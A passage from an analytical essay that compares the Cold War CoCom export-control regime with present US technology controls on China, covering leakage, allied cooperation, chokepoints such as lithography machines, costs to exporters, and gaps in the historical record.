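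The argument that controls leak is stronger. American officials say a Chinese buyer can set up a shell company in days, while investigators may take years to expose it. China can also get technology in ways the Soviet Union could not, such as renting computing power. Its companies have built on foreign technology, and they now make about 80% of the world's exported solar cells.

Allied support may also be harder to keep. Trade with the Soviet bloc was never more than about 10% of the CoCom countries' total. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it can retaliate by withholding minerals. CoCom's members also made decisions together, while the United States now bargains with one government at a time, which gives Chinese companies months to stockpile. Lind and Mastanduno still advise against a new CoCom, because a formal organisation would force countries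 such as South Korea to choose sides.

The main argument against this pessimism is that today's controls target technologies with fewer alternative suppliers than anything CoCom controlled. General Electric's rotor is probably the closest Cold War equivalent, but a French company was licensed to make it and the Soviet Union was already testing a rival. ASML is the only company that sells extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, and it has not licensed anyone else to make them. Almost every chip factory also depends on American equipment or design software.

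That dependence also makes American rules easier to enforce abroad, because a company that will need American machines again next year has much more to lose by disobeying than one that already has the technical drawings. In 1982 the US government tried to restrict what a French company could sell, and the French government told the company to ignore the order. When the US government told TSMC in 2020 to stop making Huawei's chips, TSMC complied.

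Lind and Mastanduno accept that the technology is concentrated in friendly countries, but they doubt that governments will have the discipline to limit controls to it. They are probably right about the long list of ordinary chips, companies and tools, where China has other suppliers or can make its own. CoCom is a poor guide to controls on lithography machines and advanced memory, because it never controlled anything so hard to replace for so long.

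### What controls cost the countries that impose them

The National Academies estimated in 1987 that controls were costing American exporters $9.3 billion a year. The contracts for all the compressor stations on the Siberian gas pipeline were worth $1.5 billion in total, so famous embargoes can account for only a small part of that cost. Most of it must have come from ordinary business that companies lost or never tried to win.

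The benefit to the United States is much harder to estimate. Soviet officials calculated that Western technology had saved the two ministries that benefited most about $800 million in research between 1976 and 1980, or $160 million a year. About half of their requests for such technology had been fully met. If the other half would have saved the same amount, controls and secrecy together were costing those ministries another $160 million a year, while American exporters were losing almost 60 times as much.

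This comparison understates the case for the controls. It covers only two of 12 ministries and leaves out the cost of factories and equipment. More importantly, it leaves out the cost of defending against new weapons, which can be far greater than the cost of the research behind them. The Defense Department tried to estimate the cost of defense in 1985, but the National Academies panel found its method and conclusions unconvincing. Nobody has produced a better figure, so it remains unclear whether CoCom passed Schelling's test.

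Every product on CoCom's list meant paperwork and lost customers for exporters, but most of the military benefit probably came from controlling a few advanced computers and production machines. If so, CoCom could have dropped many ordinary products and saved exporters a lot of money without helping the Soviet Union much. American satellite makers complained of similarly broad controls after 1999, when the law treated even minor parts as weapons.

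Controls can also hurt the country that imposes them in other ways. The 1982 embargo damaged American companies' reputation as reliable suppliers. The Soviet Union looked for turbines and pipelaying machines that Washington couldn't block, and found the pipelayers in Japan.

### The cases that nobody recorded

Violations of export controls are much better documented than cases where the controls worked. Toshiba's sale of milling machines to the Soviet Union led to a trial, a law and years of newspaper stories. A Soviet factory that was refused the same kind of machine and made do with an old one would have left at most a letter in a ministry's files. The National Academies panel warned that the few known cases of spying and diversion might not be representative. If historians hear mostly about violations, they will overestimate how often controls fail.

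The record is also biased in the other direction, because countries celebrate the technology they build under an embargo, such as India's supercomputer and rocket engine. Projects that a government abandoned because it couldn't get a part are easy to miss, and they may include the longest delays. Argentina's missile is the only cancelled project among the ten cases, and money and politics probably contributed more to its cancellation than missing parts did.

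Historians could avoid some of this by starting from refusals instead of scandals. CoCom refused only 31 requests in 1977, so someone with access to the archives could find out what each buyer did next.
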